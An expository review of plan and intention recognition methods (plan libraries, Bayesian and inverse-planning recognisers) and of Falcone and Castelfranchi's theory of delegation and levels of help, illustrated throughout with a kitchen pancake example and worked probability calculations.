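# Plan and intention recognition in cooperative agents, and how its errors cause delegation mismatches

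## Delegation, levels of help and plan recognition

Plan recognition means inferring what another agent is trying to achieve, and by what steps, from its actions, words and circumstances. Psychologists and computer scientists have worked on it since the 1970s. The conference tutorial *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)* (Mirsky, Keren and Geib, 2026) cites a 1978 definition by Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson, in which the recogniser takes in a sequence of actions, infers the goal behind it, and organises the actions into a structure that shows how each one serves the goal. Any agent that helps another, whether a person, a robot or a software assistant, needs some version of this ability, because help is of little use if it doesn't fit what the other agent is doing.

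Cooperation also involves delegation, in which one agent, the client, relies on another, the contractor or helper, to perform an action in the client's plan. A delegation mismatch occurs when the task the contractor takes on differs from the one the client meant to delegate. One cause is a recognition error, meaning a false or incomplete belief about the other agent's goal, plan or beliefs, or about which part of the plan has been delegated.

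A helper's action alone may not show whether it misread a person's goal or chose to do more than she asked. For example, Ana is making pancakes and asks a helper for the milk. The helper brings the milk and also turns on the oven, which Ana doesn't need because pancakes cook in a pan. The helper may have seen flour, eggs and milk and thought she was baking a cake. Or it may have known she was making pancakes and wanted somewhere warm to keep the finished ones.

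### Goals, plans and intentions

A goal is a result that an agent wants to bring about. A plan is the goal together with the steps towards it. Van-Horenbeke and Peer (2021), in *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition*, distinguish goal recognition from plan recognition in the same way. Goal recognition takes observed actions and returns the goal that best explains them, or several goals with a probability for each. Plan recognition returns the goal along with the actions already taken, the actions still to come and the relations among them.

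What counts as a goal depends on the level of description. In Van-Horenbeke and Peer's example, going to the bakery is a step towards getting bread, which is a step towards lunch, but for someone who hasn't left the house yet, going to the bakery is itself a goal. Similarly, Ana wants the milk for pancakes, and presumably wants the pancakes for breakfast. A helper can identify one of these goals correctly and still be wrong about the higher-level goal it serves.

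A recogniser that has identified the plan also knows the goal, but the reverse does not always hold. Masters and Vered (2021) make this point in *What's the Context?*, a survey of the assumptions behind goal recognition research. They found several papers that use the two terms interchangeably, and they recommend keeping them apart. The goal may be enough for a distant observer, but a helper usually needs more. A helper who knows only that Ana wants pancakes cannot tell whether she wants the milk now or after she has sifted the flour.

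Intention is a harder notion, and the account most relevant to planning is the philosopher Michael Bratman's. Some philosophers had tried to reduce an intention to a combination of desires and beliefs. Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* rejects this reduction because people are planning creatures, who often settle in advance what they will do. Ana might want pancakes and also want to go back to bed, and believe that she could do either. Once she intends to make pancakes, she stops weighing the two and starts thinking about the milk she will need. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which a person fills in by further reasoning and which help people coordinate over time and with one another. Intentions can do this only if they are stable. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* describes prior intentions as rationally resistant to reconsideration, often through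 habit and without fresh deliberation. An intention in this sense is a commitment, which makes it worth recognising because a helper can prepare for the person's next step more than it could for a passing wish.

Researchers use the word "intention" more loosely than Bratman does. Mirsky and colleagues advise against the term "intent recognition" because it can mean recognizing a commitment to a plan, a belief about what one's own actions will bring about, or, in military usage, what the senior officer wanted to happen. Van-Horenbeke and Peer add that in language technology the phrase usually means working out from a single sentence what a person wants. In Bratman's sense, intention recognition means inferring what an agent is committed to doing, as distinct from what it merely wishes for or could do.

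### Watching, signalling and hiding

How much a recogniser can learn depends on the attitude of the agent it observes. *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, by Goldman, Geib and Miller, credits Cohen, Perrault and Allen (1981) with distinguishing keyhole recognition from intended recognition. In keyhole recognition, the observer just watches the agent act. In intended recognition, the agent cooperates by acting so that the observer will understand. *A Simplistic Approach to Keyhole Plan Recognition*, by Waern and Stenborg (1995), also lists obstructed recognition, which others call adversarial or deceptive recognition, where the agent knows about the observer and actively hinders it.

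All three can occur in the kitchen. A helper who watches from the doorway while Ana takes down the flour is doing keyhole recognition. If Ana holds up an empty milk carton and looks at the helper, she is making her intention easy to read. If the pancakes are a surprise for the helper's birthday, she may leave a cookbook open on the counter to mislead the helper.

Masters and Vered found that keyhole recognition is the default in the literature and seems to apply when a paper does not state an assumption. They also stress that these labels describe the situation from the observer's point of view, so an observer can be wrong about the setting as well as the goal. For example, a helper might treat an idle glance at the fridge as a request.

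In intended recognition, the observed agent is trying to help, so the recogniser has more information than in keyhole recognition. Waern and Stenborg argue that using this extra information requires a more complex recogniser. It has to interpret how the other agent expresses itself, which takes knowledge of that agent's language and of what it knows about the domain. Sometimes the recogniser must even reason about what the other agent thinks the recogniser can do.

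Waern and Stenborg studied whether software could tell from people's reading behaviour which items in an online news system interested them. They videotaped two users who thought aloud as they read, then observed three more who read in silence. Browsing was easy to distinguish from searching, but interest was harder to identify. The researchers had expected people to spend a long time on an article, or go back and forth in it, if it interested them. Several readers did this because the article was cryptic and they could not decide whether it was interesting, and in every such case they concluded that it was not relevant to them. Users also switched strategies when they grew bored, without considering whether the computer should know. Five readers are too few to show how common any of this is, but they are enough to show that the same behaviour can come from opposite states of mind.

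The obstructed setting matters least for help. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, Geib and Goldman (2001) had to give up the usual assumption that the observer sees every action, but a client who wants help rarely hides actions on purpose.

Real help tends to mix keyhole and intended recognition. Ana means the helper to understand her request for milk (intended recognition), but she takes down the flour without trying to tell the helper anything (keyhole recognition). A good helper uses both, and its help changes the scene it is watching. Goldman, Geib and Miller asked how an agent should reason when it infers another agent's plan, acts on that agent's behalf and then sees that agent act again. They knew of no system at the time that handled this case properly.

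### Delegation and adoption

The fullest theory of what passes between client and contractor comes from Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi, of Italy's National Research Council. Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999), in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, start from plans. An agent A delegates when it builds its plan around something that another agent, B, is to do, because A needs that action or would welcome it. What A delegates is a task, which they define as a pair

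x = (α, g),

where α is an action and g the state of the world that results from it. They insist on the pair because neither half travels alone. Whoever delegates an action also delegates some result of it, and whoever delegates a result also delegates at least one action that produces it, even without knowing which. In Ana's request, α is fetching the carton and g is milk within her reach.

They write Delegates(A B x) for the client's side and Adopts(B A x) for the contractor's. In adoption, B has a goal because A has it, and only for as long as A does. If Ana gives up on making pancakes, a helper who was fetching milk only because she wanted it has no reason to continue. Both relations consist of mental states (beliefs, goals, intentions and commitments), and either can exist in just one agent's mind, without any outward interaction.

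Weak delegation is the clearest case of this. Suppose Ana's flatmate always lays the table on Saturdays, and Ana leaves the plates to the flatmate without a word. A weakly delegates x to B under these conditions:

- (a) Achieving x is a goal of A.
- (b) A believes that another agent, B, has the power to achieve x.
- (c) A believes that B will achieve x in time and, if B is a thinking agent, that B intends to.
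- (d) A prefers to achieve x through B.
- (e) Achieving x through B is a goal of A.
- (f) A has the goal of not achieving x itself, and has it because of (e).

Falcone and Castelfranchi call the first four conditions the potential for relying on B, or A's trust in B, and the last two the decision to rely on B. This reliance involves no request or agreement, and Castelfranchi notes in *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents* that the other agent can be unaware that anybody is counting on it. Condition (c) requires the client to recognise the contractor's intention, and if Ana is wrong about what the flatmate intends, nobody lays the table. Recognition is therefore needed in both directions.

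Strict delegation rests on explicit agreement. Before the agreement, A has a goal x, believes that B can achieve it and prefers to achieve it through B, while B believes that it can achieve x. After the agreement, these facts become mutual beliefs, meaning that each party believes them and believes that the other does too. The two also mutually believe that A expects B to achieve x in time, relies on B for it and does not intend to do it itself. They hold the same kind of belief about B, who believes that x is A's goal, has a social commitment to A to achieve it and intends to do so. Strict delegation requires strict adoption and vice versa, so Falcone and Castelfranchi treat the two as a single relation, a contract.

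These mutual beliefs are all about x, and the definition assumes that both agents have the same x in mind. An exchange like "could you get the milk?" and "sure" doesn't guarantee that they do.

The risk grows as the client leaves more room for interpretation. In closed delegation, the client specifies the task completely and the contractor is expected only to execute it. In open delegation, the client gives only a complex or abstract action, or just a result ("get breakfast ready"), and the contractor finds the means. Delegation can also be open about when to act, as in "if it is the case, do x", where the contractor decides when it is the case. Open delegation always includes further tasks, at least finding a plan and often choosing among plans. The client also has to decide whether it, the contractor, a third agent or nobody will check the result.

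Falcone and Castelfranchi think that even a careful client usually cannot specify everything. Clients delegate openly out of convenience or limited skill, but also because they do not know enough about the world in which the contractor will act. Ana, for example, may not know which shelf the milk is on. Even the strictest order leaves an autonomous agent to monitor and adapt its own movements. When a client openly delegates only part of a plan, the contractor may not know the rest of the plan and the client may not know how the contractor does its part, so the two can carry out a plan that neither of them fully knows.

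Falcone and Castelfranchi define open and closed delegation separately for each party, based on what the client believes it is delegating and what the contractor believes it is adopting. Ana may think she has asked for one carton of milk while the helper thinks she has put it in charge of breakfast. Falcone and Castelfranchi note that misunderstanding and conflict can arise when the two parties interpret a task's specification differently or at different levels of detail.

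### Levels of help

Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that a contractor that understands the plan around a task can help more than one that does exactly what was asked, because the client's knowledge is limited and the task it delegates may be impossible, useless or harmful to its other goals. They therefore grade adoption by how it compares with what the client delegated. *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2000) adds sub-help to these levels, and *Effects of Robot's Adaptive Autonomy on Users Experience in a Museum Scenario* (Cantucci, Marini and Falcone, 2024) explains it. In the examples below, Ana has asked for the milk from the fridge.

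| Level | What the contractor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-help | Fails at the delegated task but achieves a sub-goal of it | The helper takes the milk out of the fridge, cannot get past the open dishwasher, and leaves the carton on the far counter |
| Literal help | Adopts exactly what the client delegated | The helper brings the milk from the fridge |
| Over-help | Goes beyond the delegated task without changing the client's plan | The helper brings the milk and also the eggs, which the recipe needs next |
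| Critical help | Achieves the relevant results but changes the action or plan | The milk in the fridge has gone sour, so the helper brings a fresh carton from the pantry |
| Critical over-help | Goes beyond the task and also changes the action or plan | The helper brings the fresh carton from the pantry, and the eggs |
| Hyper-critical help | Serves a goal or interest the client had not considered, and neither performs the delegated action nor fully achieves its results | The helper leaves the milk where it is and reminds Ana that she has to fast for a blood test |

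Cantucci and colleagues tested critical help on visitors to the Palazzo delle Esposizioni in Rome. Nao, a small humanoid robot, asked each of 84 visitors about their favourite and least favourite artistic periods and their tolerance for crowded rooms, then offered them a virtual tour on a screen. Every visitor took two tours, in varying order. For the literal tour, the robot picked the most important works from the period the visitor had named. For the critical tour, it weighed the importance of works against simulated crowding and could choose works from other periods because it inferred that the visitor would care about major works from those periods too.

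Visitors rated the quality of the critical tour higher, averaging 3.52 against 3.17 on a five-point scale, but rated the robot's choice lower, at 3.48 against 3.82. Part of that drop may come from the question, which asked visitors to compare the choice with the tastes they had expressed, and critical help departs from those tastes by design. Still, people can evidently like what they get and be less pleased with how the helper chose it. The visitor never mentioned major works from other periods, and Cantucci and colleagues also warn that the robot can misinterpret the visitor when it gives this kind of help.

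### The mismatches the theory leaves out

Over-help, critical help and the rest are all mismatches between delegation and adoption. Falcone and Castelfranchi set out to explain collaborative conflicts, in which the contractor understands what the client wants and departs from it out of willingness to help. Their 1999 paper excludes mismatches that come from simple misunderstandings of the client's request or the contractor's offer, or from a "wrong or incomplete plan/intention recognition" by the contractor. The abstract of their 2000 journal article also excludes conflicts due to misunderstanding, along with those due to the helper's personal interest.

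The restriction is useful because it isolates conflicts that would remain even with perfect understanding. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that such conflicts are usually mild because the contractor means well and the client has normally entitled it to take some initiative, so both know the client will not object or be surprised. Clients do sometimes object, however, on grounds of coordination, results or rank.

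But the levels of help depend heavily on plan recognition, whose failures the restriction excludes. Falcone and Castelfranchi write that an agent must be able to recognise and reason about the client's goals, plans and interests to give anything beyond literal help. Later robots built on the theory work this way. The robot in *Collaborative Autonomy* (Cantucci and Falcone, 2022) restricts or expands a delegated task partly according to the mental states it attributes to the user. If the attribution is false, the robot can choose the wrong level of help, or the right level for a plan the user does not have.

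In the oven example, suppose the helper wrongly believes that Ana is baking a cake. If she were, turning on the oven would be a clear case of over-help, because it goes beyond her request without changing the plan. Given her actual plan, it wastes electricity and heats the kitchen needlessly. The helper intended to do a little extra and was also mistaken about her plan, so both explanations of its act can be true.

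Falcone and Castelfranchi write x for the task the client delegates and x′ for the different task the contractor adopts. They study cases in which the contractor knows what x is but prefers x′ for the client's sake. They set aside cases in which the contractor mistakes x′ for what the client asked for, or identifies x correctly but misunderstands the plan it belongs to. Explaining those cases requires an account of how a helper forms its beliefs about x and the surrounding plan.

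## Inferring a goal from observed actions

Ana takes out flour and eggs, then sugar. She is making pancakes, but a helper that has just entered the kitchen doesn't know that. To work it out from her actions, the helper needs a list of things she might be making and a way to judge how well each fits what it has seen.

Researchers have used two main methods to infer a goal from observed actions. In the older one, the recogniser matches the actions against a plan library, which is a store of known plans for each goal. Inverse planning replaces the stored plans with a planning algorithm. The recogniser has a list of possible goals and a description of what each action does, and it runs the algorithm to work out how someone would pursue each goal.

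### The fewest plans that explain everything

Henry Kautz and James Allen published "Generalized Plan Recognition" in 1986, and Goldman, Geib and Miller wrote in *A New Model of Plan Recognition* that it had framed the discussion ever since. Kautz and Allen look for the smallest set of top-level plans that accounts for every observed action. *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) illustrates this with a library of four activities: hiking involves going to the woods, hunting involves getting a gun and going to the woods, robbing a bank involves getting a gun and going to a bank, and cashing a cheque involves only going to a bank.

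Suppose the recogniser sees someone get a gun. The plan library alone doesn't justify any conclusion, because knowing that hunters get guns doesn't rule out other reasons for getting one. Kautz therefore assumes that the library is complete, so every observed step must belong to some plan in it. If hunting and robbing a bank are the only plans in the library that include getting a gun, the person must be doing one or the other.

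Next, the person goes to a bank. The observations now fit either a robbery or a hunting trip plus a cheque to cash. Kautz also assumes that all the observations belong to a single top-level plan unless there is reason to believe otherwise, so the recogniser infers a robbery. If further evidence rules out a robbery, it infers two unrelated plans, hunting and cashing a cheque.

When several equally simple explanations remain, the recogniser concludes what they have in common, which can be enough for a helper to act on. Pancakes and cake both use flour and eggs, and a helper who knows only that Ana is making one or the other can already get out a mixing bowl.

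However, the explanation with the fewest plans may not be the most likely. Someone who picks up a gun and goes to a bank is probably more often a hunter who needs cash than a robber. Kautz acknowledges that his theory cannot capture such differences in likelihood, while a probabilistic approach can.

### Weighing the explanations

*A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition* (Charniak and Goldman, 1991) uses a knowledge base and rules to build a Bayesian network, a diagram of how some facts make others more or less likely. It then evaluates the network to find the most probable plans.

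The calculation rests on Bayes' rule. The helper starts with a prior probability for each goal. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood of each observed action, meaning the probability that Ana would do this if she had that goal, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For a goal G and two observations o₁ and o₂,

P(G | o₁, o₂) ∝ P(G) × P(o₁ | G) × P(o₂ | G).

This form assumes that, for any given goal, one observation doesn't change how likely the other is. Suppose Ana makes pancakes on 50% of Saturdays, cake on 30% and fresh pasta on 20%, and the helper uses the likelihoods in this table.

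| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of taking out flour and eggs | Likelihood of taking out sugar | Product | Posterior | Posterior with likelihoods cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancakes | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.120 | 0.355 | 0.058 |
| Cake | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.216 | 0.639 | 0.942 |
| Pasta | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.006 | under 0.001 |

After the flour and eggs, pancakes are still the more likely goal, at 0.59 against 0.35 for cake. After the sugar, cake becomes more likely, at about 0.64, even though Ana is making pancakes.

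If the helper's probabilities are accurate, cake is the best guess, but over many such mornings it will be wrong about 36% of the time. Some recognition errors result from incomplete evidence rather than faulty reasoning, and a helper that tracks its uncertainty can allow for them.

The last column shows a worse kind of error, in which the helper overrates how reliably actions reveal goals. The table represents this by cubing every likelihood. The probability of cake rises to about 0.94. Cake is still the top guess, but its odds against pancakes have gone from less than 2 to 1 to more than 16 to 1. A helper can easily make this mistake by counting one trip to the cupboard as three independent clues (opening the door, lifting out the bag and setting it down), which cubes the likelihood.

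A recogniser also has to decide whether an observation is related to the plan. *Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life* (Charniak and Goldman, 1989) compares two short stories about a man named Jack who kills himself. In one he gets a rope, and in the other there is a rope in the closet. In real life, only Jack's getting the rope would strongly suggest a hanging, but readers tend to suspect one in both stories because they expect the details an author mentions to matter.

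The key number in their network is E, the prior probability that the object someone notices is the same as the object the plan uses. If P(r) is the prior probability that an arbitrary object is a rope, and both numbers are small, then noticing a rope multiplies the probability of a plan that needs one by roughly

1 + E / P(r).

The probability doubles when E equals P(r) and hardly changes when E is much smaller than P(r). Common objects have a high P(r), so a sugar bowl that always stands on the counter is very weak evidence of what Ana is making. If she fetches the sugar herself, her action connects it to her plan. A spoken request for sugar is more like the story, because people tend to mention relevant things.

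### Several plans at once

People often pursue two or more plans at once, and a helper rarely sees everything they do. Goldman, Geib and Miller deal with this by modelling how an agent carries out its plans. The agent chooses one or more goals and a method for each. The steps it can then perform make up the pending set. The agent picks one, performs it, removes it from the set and adds any steps it has made possible. To recognise the plan, the observer works backwards from an observed action to the goals and methods that would have put it in the pending set.

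In this model, Ana can make coffee and pancakes together, with the steps in any workable order. One action can serve two plans, as when she boils water for both coffee and pasta. An action can also serve no larger plan. In the industrial control rooms that Goldman, Geib and Miller had in mind, operators often glance at a temperature reading when they have nothing else to do.

The model also lets the observer learn from what the agent doesn't do. In the paper's example, a space station operator opens a panel and starts a generator. These steps fit both a plan to produce more power and a plan to produce more oxygen, but the oxygen plan also requires starting the oxygen generator. As the operator does other things without taking that step, the power plan becomes more and more likely. Goldman, Geib and Miller argue that earlier systems could not reason like this because they could not represent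 that an action had not happened yet.

The same reasoning can correct the kitchen helper's guess. Suppose Ana has mixed her batter. If it is for pancakes, it has to rest, and she has only tidying to do in the meantime. If it is for a cake, she also has a tin to grease. Goldman, Geib and Miller assume that an agent is equally likely to pick any pending action, so if she were making a cake, she would choose to grease the tin half the time. Each time she tidies something instead, the odds of cake against pancakes halve. After three tidying jobs, the probability of cake has fallen from 0.64 to about 0.18.

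A helper must be careful about evidence it created. If the helper put the sugar on the counter, the sugar's presence there isn't evidence of Ana's plan. Goldman, Geib and Miller handle this with Judea Pearl's theory of interventions, which separates the effects of an outside action from what the observed agent would have done anyway.

They tested all their examples with a proof-of-concept interpreter and did not claim that it was efficient. Geib and Goldman's 2009 system PHATT (Probabilistic Hostile Agent Task Tracker) turned the idea into a working algorithm. PHATT treats the plan library as a kind of grammar, in which making breakfast consists of making a drink and making food, much as a sentence consists of phrases. Each observed action can continue a plan already under way or start a new one, and PHATT builds every combination that fits. Each combination is an explanation with its own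 weight, and the probability of a goal is the combined weight of the explanations that include it divided by the combined weight of all explanations. Geib and Goldman's work on hostile agents had also allowed an explanation to include steps the observer missed. If Ana is whisking a wet batter and the helper never saw her pour the milk, she presumably poured it while the helper was out of the room.

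The number of explanations can grow very quickly, and Mirsky and colleagues identify the need to build the complete set as PHATT's main limitation. One way to reduce computation is to return less information. Mirsky and Gal's *SLIM* (2017) notes that YAPPR, a more efficient relative of PHATT, gives probabilities for goals but no longer represents the plans symbolically. A helper therefore loses information it may need, such as whether the eggs have gone in yet. The SLIM algorithm builds partial plans from the bottom up as actions arrive and joins them to a top-level goal only when necessary. SBR, a 2005 system by Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka, marks a single shared copy of the plan library and works out the agent's current step or past path on request.

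All these recognisers need someone to write the library, and the probabilistic ones also need someone to supply the probabilities. Charniak and Goldman said they would like to gather statistics for theirs but had no idea how.

### Planning in reverse

Inverse planning derives the likelihoods from how much effort each plan takes. People tend to avoid needless effort, so an action is good evidence for a goal if it is part of a low-effort plan for reaching that goal and plans without it would take more effort.

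Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, compute two costs for each candidate goal G. The first, c(G,O), is the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches G and includes the observed actions O in the right order. The other, c(G,¬O), is the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches G without including that sequence. The difference between them is

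Δ(G,O) = c(G,O) − c(G,¬O).

Ramírez and Geffner assume that an agent's probability of following a plan falls exponentially as the plan's cost rises. This gives

P(O | G) / P(¬O | G) = e^(−βΔ(G,O)).

The two probabilities add up to 1, so the likelihood is

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ(G,O))).

Bayes' rule then combines this likelihood with the prior, as before. The positive constant β sets how strongly the agent prefers cheap plans.

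For example, suppose every action costs 1, β is 1 and the only observation is that Ana takes out the sugar. Every cake recipe she knows needs sugar, so no plan for a cake avoids it, Δ is minus infinity and the likelihood is 1. Pancakes don't need sugar, so fetching it adds one step. Then Δ is 1 and the likelihood is about 0.27, close to the 0.3 in the table. But sugar also adds one step to making pasta, so pasta gets 0.27 too, while the table has 0.05. The formula gives optional and pointless ingredients the same likelihood unless they add different costs.

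An ordinary planner can find both costs without modification. Ramírez and Geffner add a marker for each observed action to the description of the world. The marker becomes true only if the agent has performed that action after all the earlier observed ones. To find c(G,O), they ask the planner to reach G with the last marker true, and to find c(G,¬O), to reach G with that marker false. The recogniser therefore solves two planning problems for each candidate goal.

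The first example in the 2010 paper follows an agent on an 11-by-11 grid with six possible destinations, A to F. Straight moves have length 1 and diagonal moves have length √2. The agent reaches E, but not by the shortest path. The 2009 version of the method accepted a goal only if some optimal plan for it fitted the observations, so it would have rejected all six here. The 2010 version rates A, B and C as most likely until step 3, C and D after step 7, and only E after step 11.

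After step 6, the cost difference is about 3.17 for A and 0.83 for C. With β at 1, the observed path is seven to eight times as likely if the agent is going to C as if it is going to A. With β at 3, it is about a thousand times as likely. An observer that sets β too high makes much the same mistake as the helper that cubed its likelihoods.

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method in six domains. They showed the recogniser between 10% and 100% of the actions in a plan for a hidden goal and checked whether that goal was among those it ranked most likely. Each result is an average over 15 problems. They derived three of the domains by hand from other researchers' plan libraries, including a kitchen in which the possible goals were to prepare breakfast, lunch or dinner. The recogniser could see someone take any of 32 objects and use any of four appliances, but not the 27 larger activities that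 these actions made up.

With an optimal planner and 10% of the kitchen actions, the true goal was among the top-ranked goals in 88% of problems. This rose to 93% with 30% of the actions and 100% with half or more. But even when the recogniser was given every action in the hidden plan, an average of 1.47 of the three goals tied for first place, so it didn't always single out the right meal.

The choice of planner affected accuracy in some domains but not others. In the kitchen domain, a greedy planner that stopped at the first plan it found had the same hit rates as the optimal planner and took about a second per problem, compared with one to eight minutes for the optimal planner. In another domain, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. The optimal planner always had the true word among its top guesses, although an average of six words tied for the top with 10% of the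 actions. The greedy planner's top guesses never included the true word with 10% of the actions, and included it only 73% of the time with all of them.

The test conditions favored the method in some respects. The actors were simulated, the true goal was always among the candidate goals, and the hidden plans were optimal in four of the six domains, all except campus and kitchen.

The formula also ignores alternative plans, because it compares only the lowest-cost plan that fits the observations with the lowest-cost plan that doesn't. If four plans for a goal have the same cost and only one fits the observations, the formula gives the observations a probability of one half. Counting all four plans would give one quarter.

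### Agents that plan imperfectly

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum developed a similar approach in psychology to explain how people infer the goals of others. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009) compares their model with people's judgements about simple animated figures moving through mazes. The model uses a Markov decision process, which describes how each action changes the situation, sometimes with uncertain results, and what reward or penalty it brings. For each goal, the observer calculates how good every action would be in every situation, assuming that the agent acts well afterwards. The observer then assigns higher probabilities to better actions but still treats worse ones as possible.

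Ramírez and Geffner point out that this requires storing a value for every combination of action, situation and goal, and that the observer must see every action. Their own method works even when the observer misses some actions, but it assumes that actions have deterministic results and that agent and observer both know the starting situation.

Both models explain a detour as a departure from a good plan that the agent could have followed. But people also make detours because they didn't think far enough ahead. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model this in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020). Their agent spends a limited time searching for a plan, carries out the partial plan it has found and then plans again. The observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan. After every action, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that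 predicted the action well and extends any plan that has run out.

Some of an agent's mistakes are informative to a recogniser that allows for short-sighted planning. If Ana heats the pan before mixing the batter and then has to take the pan off the stove, this recogniser can keep making pancakes as the leading hypothesis and explain the early heating as a failure to think ahead. A recogniser that expects efficient plans may start to doubt that she is making pancakes.

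### Learned recognisers and recent results

Much recent work replaces the hand-written library or action model with something learned from data. Mirsky and colleagues describe three varieties. Polyvyanyy and colleagues (2020) use records of past behaviour to map the usual routes to each goal, then measure how closely a new sequence of actions follows each map. GRNet (2023), a neural network, predicts which facts will be true at the end of a partly observed sequence and counts how many of them belong to each goal. Amado and colleagues (2022) use reinforcement learning to train a separate policy for each goal, then add up how good the observed actions would have been for that goal. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to success.

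Recent work has also moved into physical and multi-agent settings. Guo and colleagues (2025) used a model of a robot's motion to recognise which waypoint it was heading for, with frequent updates as it travelled. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi, 2026) addresses a harder problem, in which the observer has to infer both which agents are working together and each team's goal.

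In Thomas and colleagues' simulated world of blocks, the recogniser had 7,154,784 combinations of teams and goals to consider at every step. They trained one neural network to estimate how likely an agent is to take each action, given a candidate team and goal. A combination's score is the sum of its teams' scores, and each team's score doesn't depend on the other teams' goals. The recogniser can therefore calculate the best possible score for each division of agents into teams, and skip divisions whose best score is too low for its current top ten.

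At the final step, the shortcut built 10 complete hypotheses, the same top ten that an exhaustive search found. The two methods also agreed on the top hypothesis at every earlier step, and the shortcut made recognition between 2.43 and 2.91 times as fast overall. This comparison doesn't test whether the hypotheses were true, because both methods used the same learned scores. If those scores were poor, both methods could rank a false hypothesis first. The observer also had to see every situation and action in full, which a helper in a busy kitchen can seldom do.

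### Goals that are not on the list

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the hypotheses the helper has, so leaving out the true goal can make the helper more confident. Suppose pancakes are missing from its hypotheses, and cake and pasta share the prior in the same proportion as before, at 0.6 and 0.4. After observing the flour, eggs and sugar, the helper assigns cake a probability of 0.99.

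Checking for surprising observations doesn't help in this case. The probability of everything Ana did, averaged over the helper's hypotheses, is 0.34 when pancakes are one of those hypotheses. It rises to 0.44 when pancakes are left out, because her actions fit a cake so well.

The problem affects every method described so far. Kautz's theory recognises only plans in the library, a restriction he chose because a recogniser that could also build new plans would have an infinite number to search. A 1990 thesis, *Assimilation in Plan Recognition via Truth Maintenance with Reduced Redundancy*, observes that systems with a closed library fail when they meet a novel plan, and proposes supplying new planning information on demand. Outright failure at least shows that something is wrong, but the helper that assigns cake a 99% probability gets no such warning.

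Inverse planning is more flexible, because the planner can construct an unusual route to a known goal. It can also combine goals, whereas Ramírez and Geffner note that it's often unclear how to merge two library plans into one that achieves both goals. But the right goal must still be among the candidates. A designer could add "something else" to the list, but the helper would then need a probability that Ana would use flour, eggs and sugar when making something that isn't listed.

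### Flawed plans and false beliefs

A library of correct plans works poorly for interpreting the actions of someone who is making a mistake. *Plan Recognition For Intelligent Interfaces* (1988) describes the then-common simplification of assuming that every agent's planning knowledge is valid and complete, so that one library could be used for all of them. Kautz likewise limits his theory to correct plans.

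Suppose Ana wrongly believes pancakes need yeast. No pancake recipe in the library includes it, so the helper matches flour and yeast to bread. In a probabilistic recogniser, a likelihood of zero would rule out pancakes whatever she did afterwards, because multiplying zero by any later likelihood still gives zero. Thomas and colleagues avoid this by replacing zero with a small constant, so that an action that makes no sense for a goal counts heavily against it without eliminating it.

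Martha Pollack argued in 1986 that a recogniser should treat a plan as a set of the actor's beliefs and intentions, and keep the actor's beliefs separate from the observer's. In one of her examples, a caller wants to talk to a friend, Kathy, and asks for the phone number of a hospital that Kathy has already left. The caller's plan can't work, but a cooperative listener can still recognise it by working out what the caller must believe for the question to make sense, and can give Kathy's home number instead.

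Randall Calistri-Yeh's 1990 dissertation set out to classify every way in which a plan can fail because its maker has a misconception. It assigned probabilities to these misconceptions so that a program could search the most likely ones first. The probabilities matter because a recogniser that allows for any mistake can fit any action to any goal. For example, Ana could be taking out the yeast to make pasta because she wrongly thinks pasta contains it. In a narrower field, designers can list the likely errors in advance. According to Mirsky and colleagues, Conati and colleagues' 1997 physics tutor explicitly modelled students' incorrect plans.

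Ana may also have the right recipe in mind but an outdated belief about where things are in the kitchen. If her flatmate has moved the frying pan and put the pasta in its place, she will open the pasta cupboard when she looks for the pan. A helper that assumes she knows what is inside will take this as evidence that she plans to cook pasta.

In *HELP! Providing Proactive Support in the Presence of Knowledge Asymmetry*, Caglar and Sreedharan (2024) give an observer two models of the task, one of what the person believes and one of what the observer believes. In their example, someone in a kitchen wants to switch on either of two ovens and doesn't know that oil has spilled on the way to the right-hand one. The observer knows about the oil but not which oven the person has chosen.

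Caglar and Sreedharan merge the person's model with the observer's, keeping a separate version of each fact for each of them. The person's version determines which plans seem workable to her. The observer's version tracks what would really happen, and if a step would fail in that version, a marker called "plan_fail" becomes true. The observer can then treat "the goal is reached in the person's version, and plan_fail is true" as another candidate goal, and use an existing goal recogniser to estimate how likely it is.

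This method predicts a failure without listing every plan that might fail, but it requires a model of the person's beliefs. An observer that wrongly assumes she knows about the oil will make the wrong prediction, and will take her route to the right-hand oven as evidence that she has good reason to think the route is safe.

### Habits that look like choices

Inverse planning infers goals from effort, so its results depend on what the observer counts as effort and how carefully it expects people to avoid it, which is represented by β. An observer reads too much into small detours if β is too high and learns little from any action if β is too low. If people depart from efficiency in a regular pattern, no value of β can account for it.

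Suppose Ana always takes out the sugar on Saturdays because she has it in her coffee. The table's likelihood of 0.3 for sugar with pancakes may be right for people in general, but for her it is about 0.9. Changing that one value gives pancakes a probability of 0.62 and cake 0.37. Knowing her habits has corrected the helper's wrong guess, even though her actions are the same.

The same difficulty affects libraries that hold one set of probabilities for everyone. A helper that has watched Ana for months could estimate her probabilities, but a new helper has to start from what people usually do.

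### Goals that begin the same way

Even when the helper's list of goals is complete and its probabilities are right, the actions may not identify the goal. Flour and eggs make pasta less likely, but they have a likelihood of 0.8 under both pancakes and cake, so the odds of pancakes against cake stay at their prior value of 5 to 3. Until Ana does something that is more likely under one goal than the other, the helper's preference between the two comes entirely from its priors.

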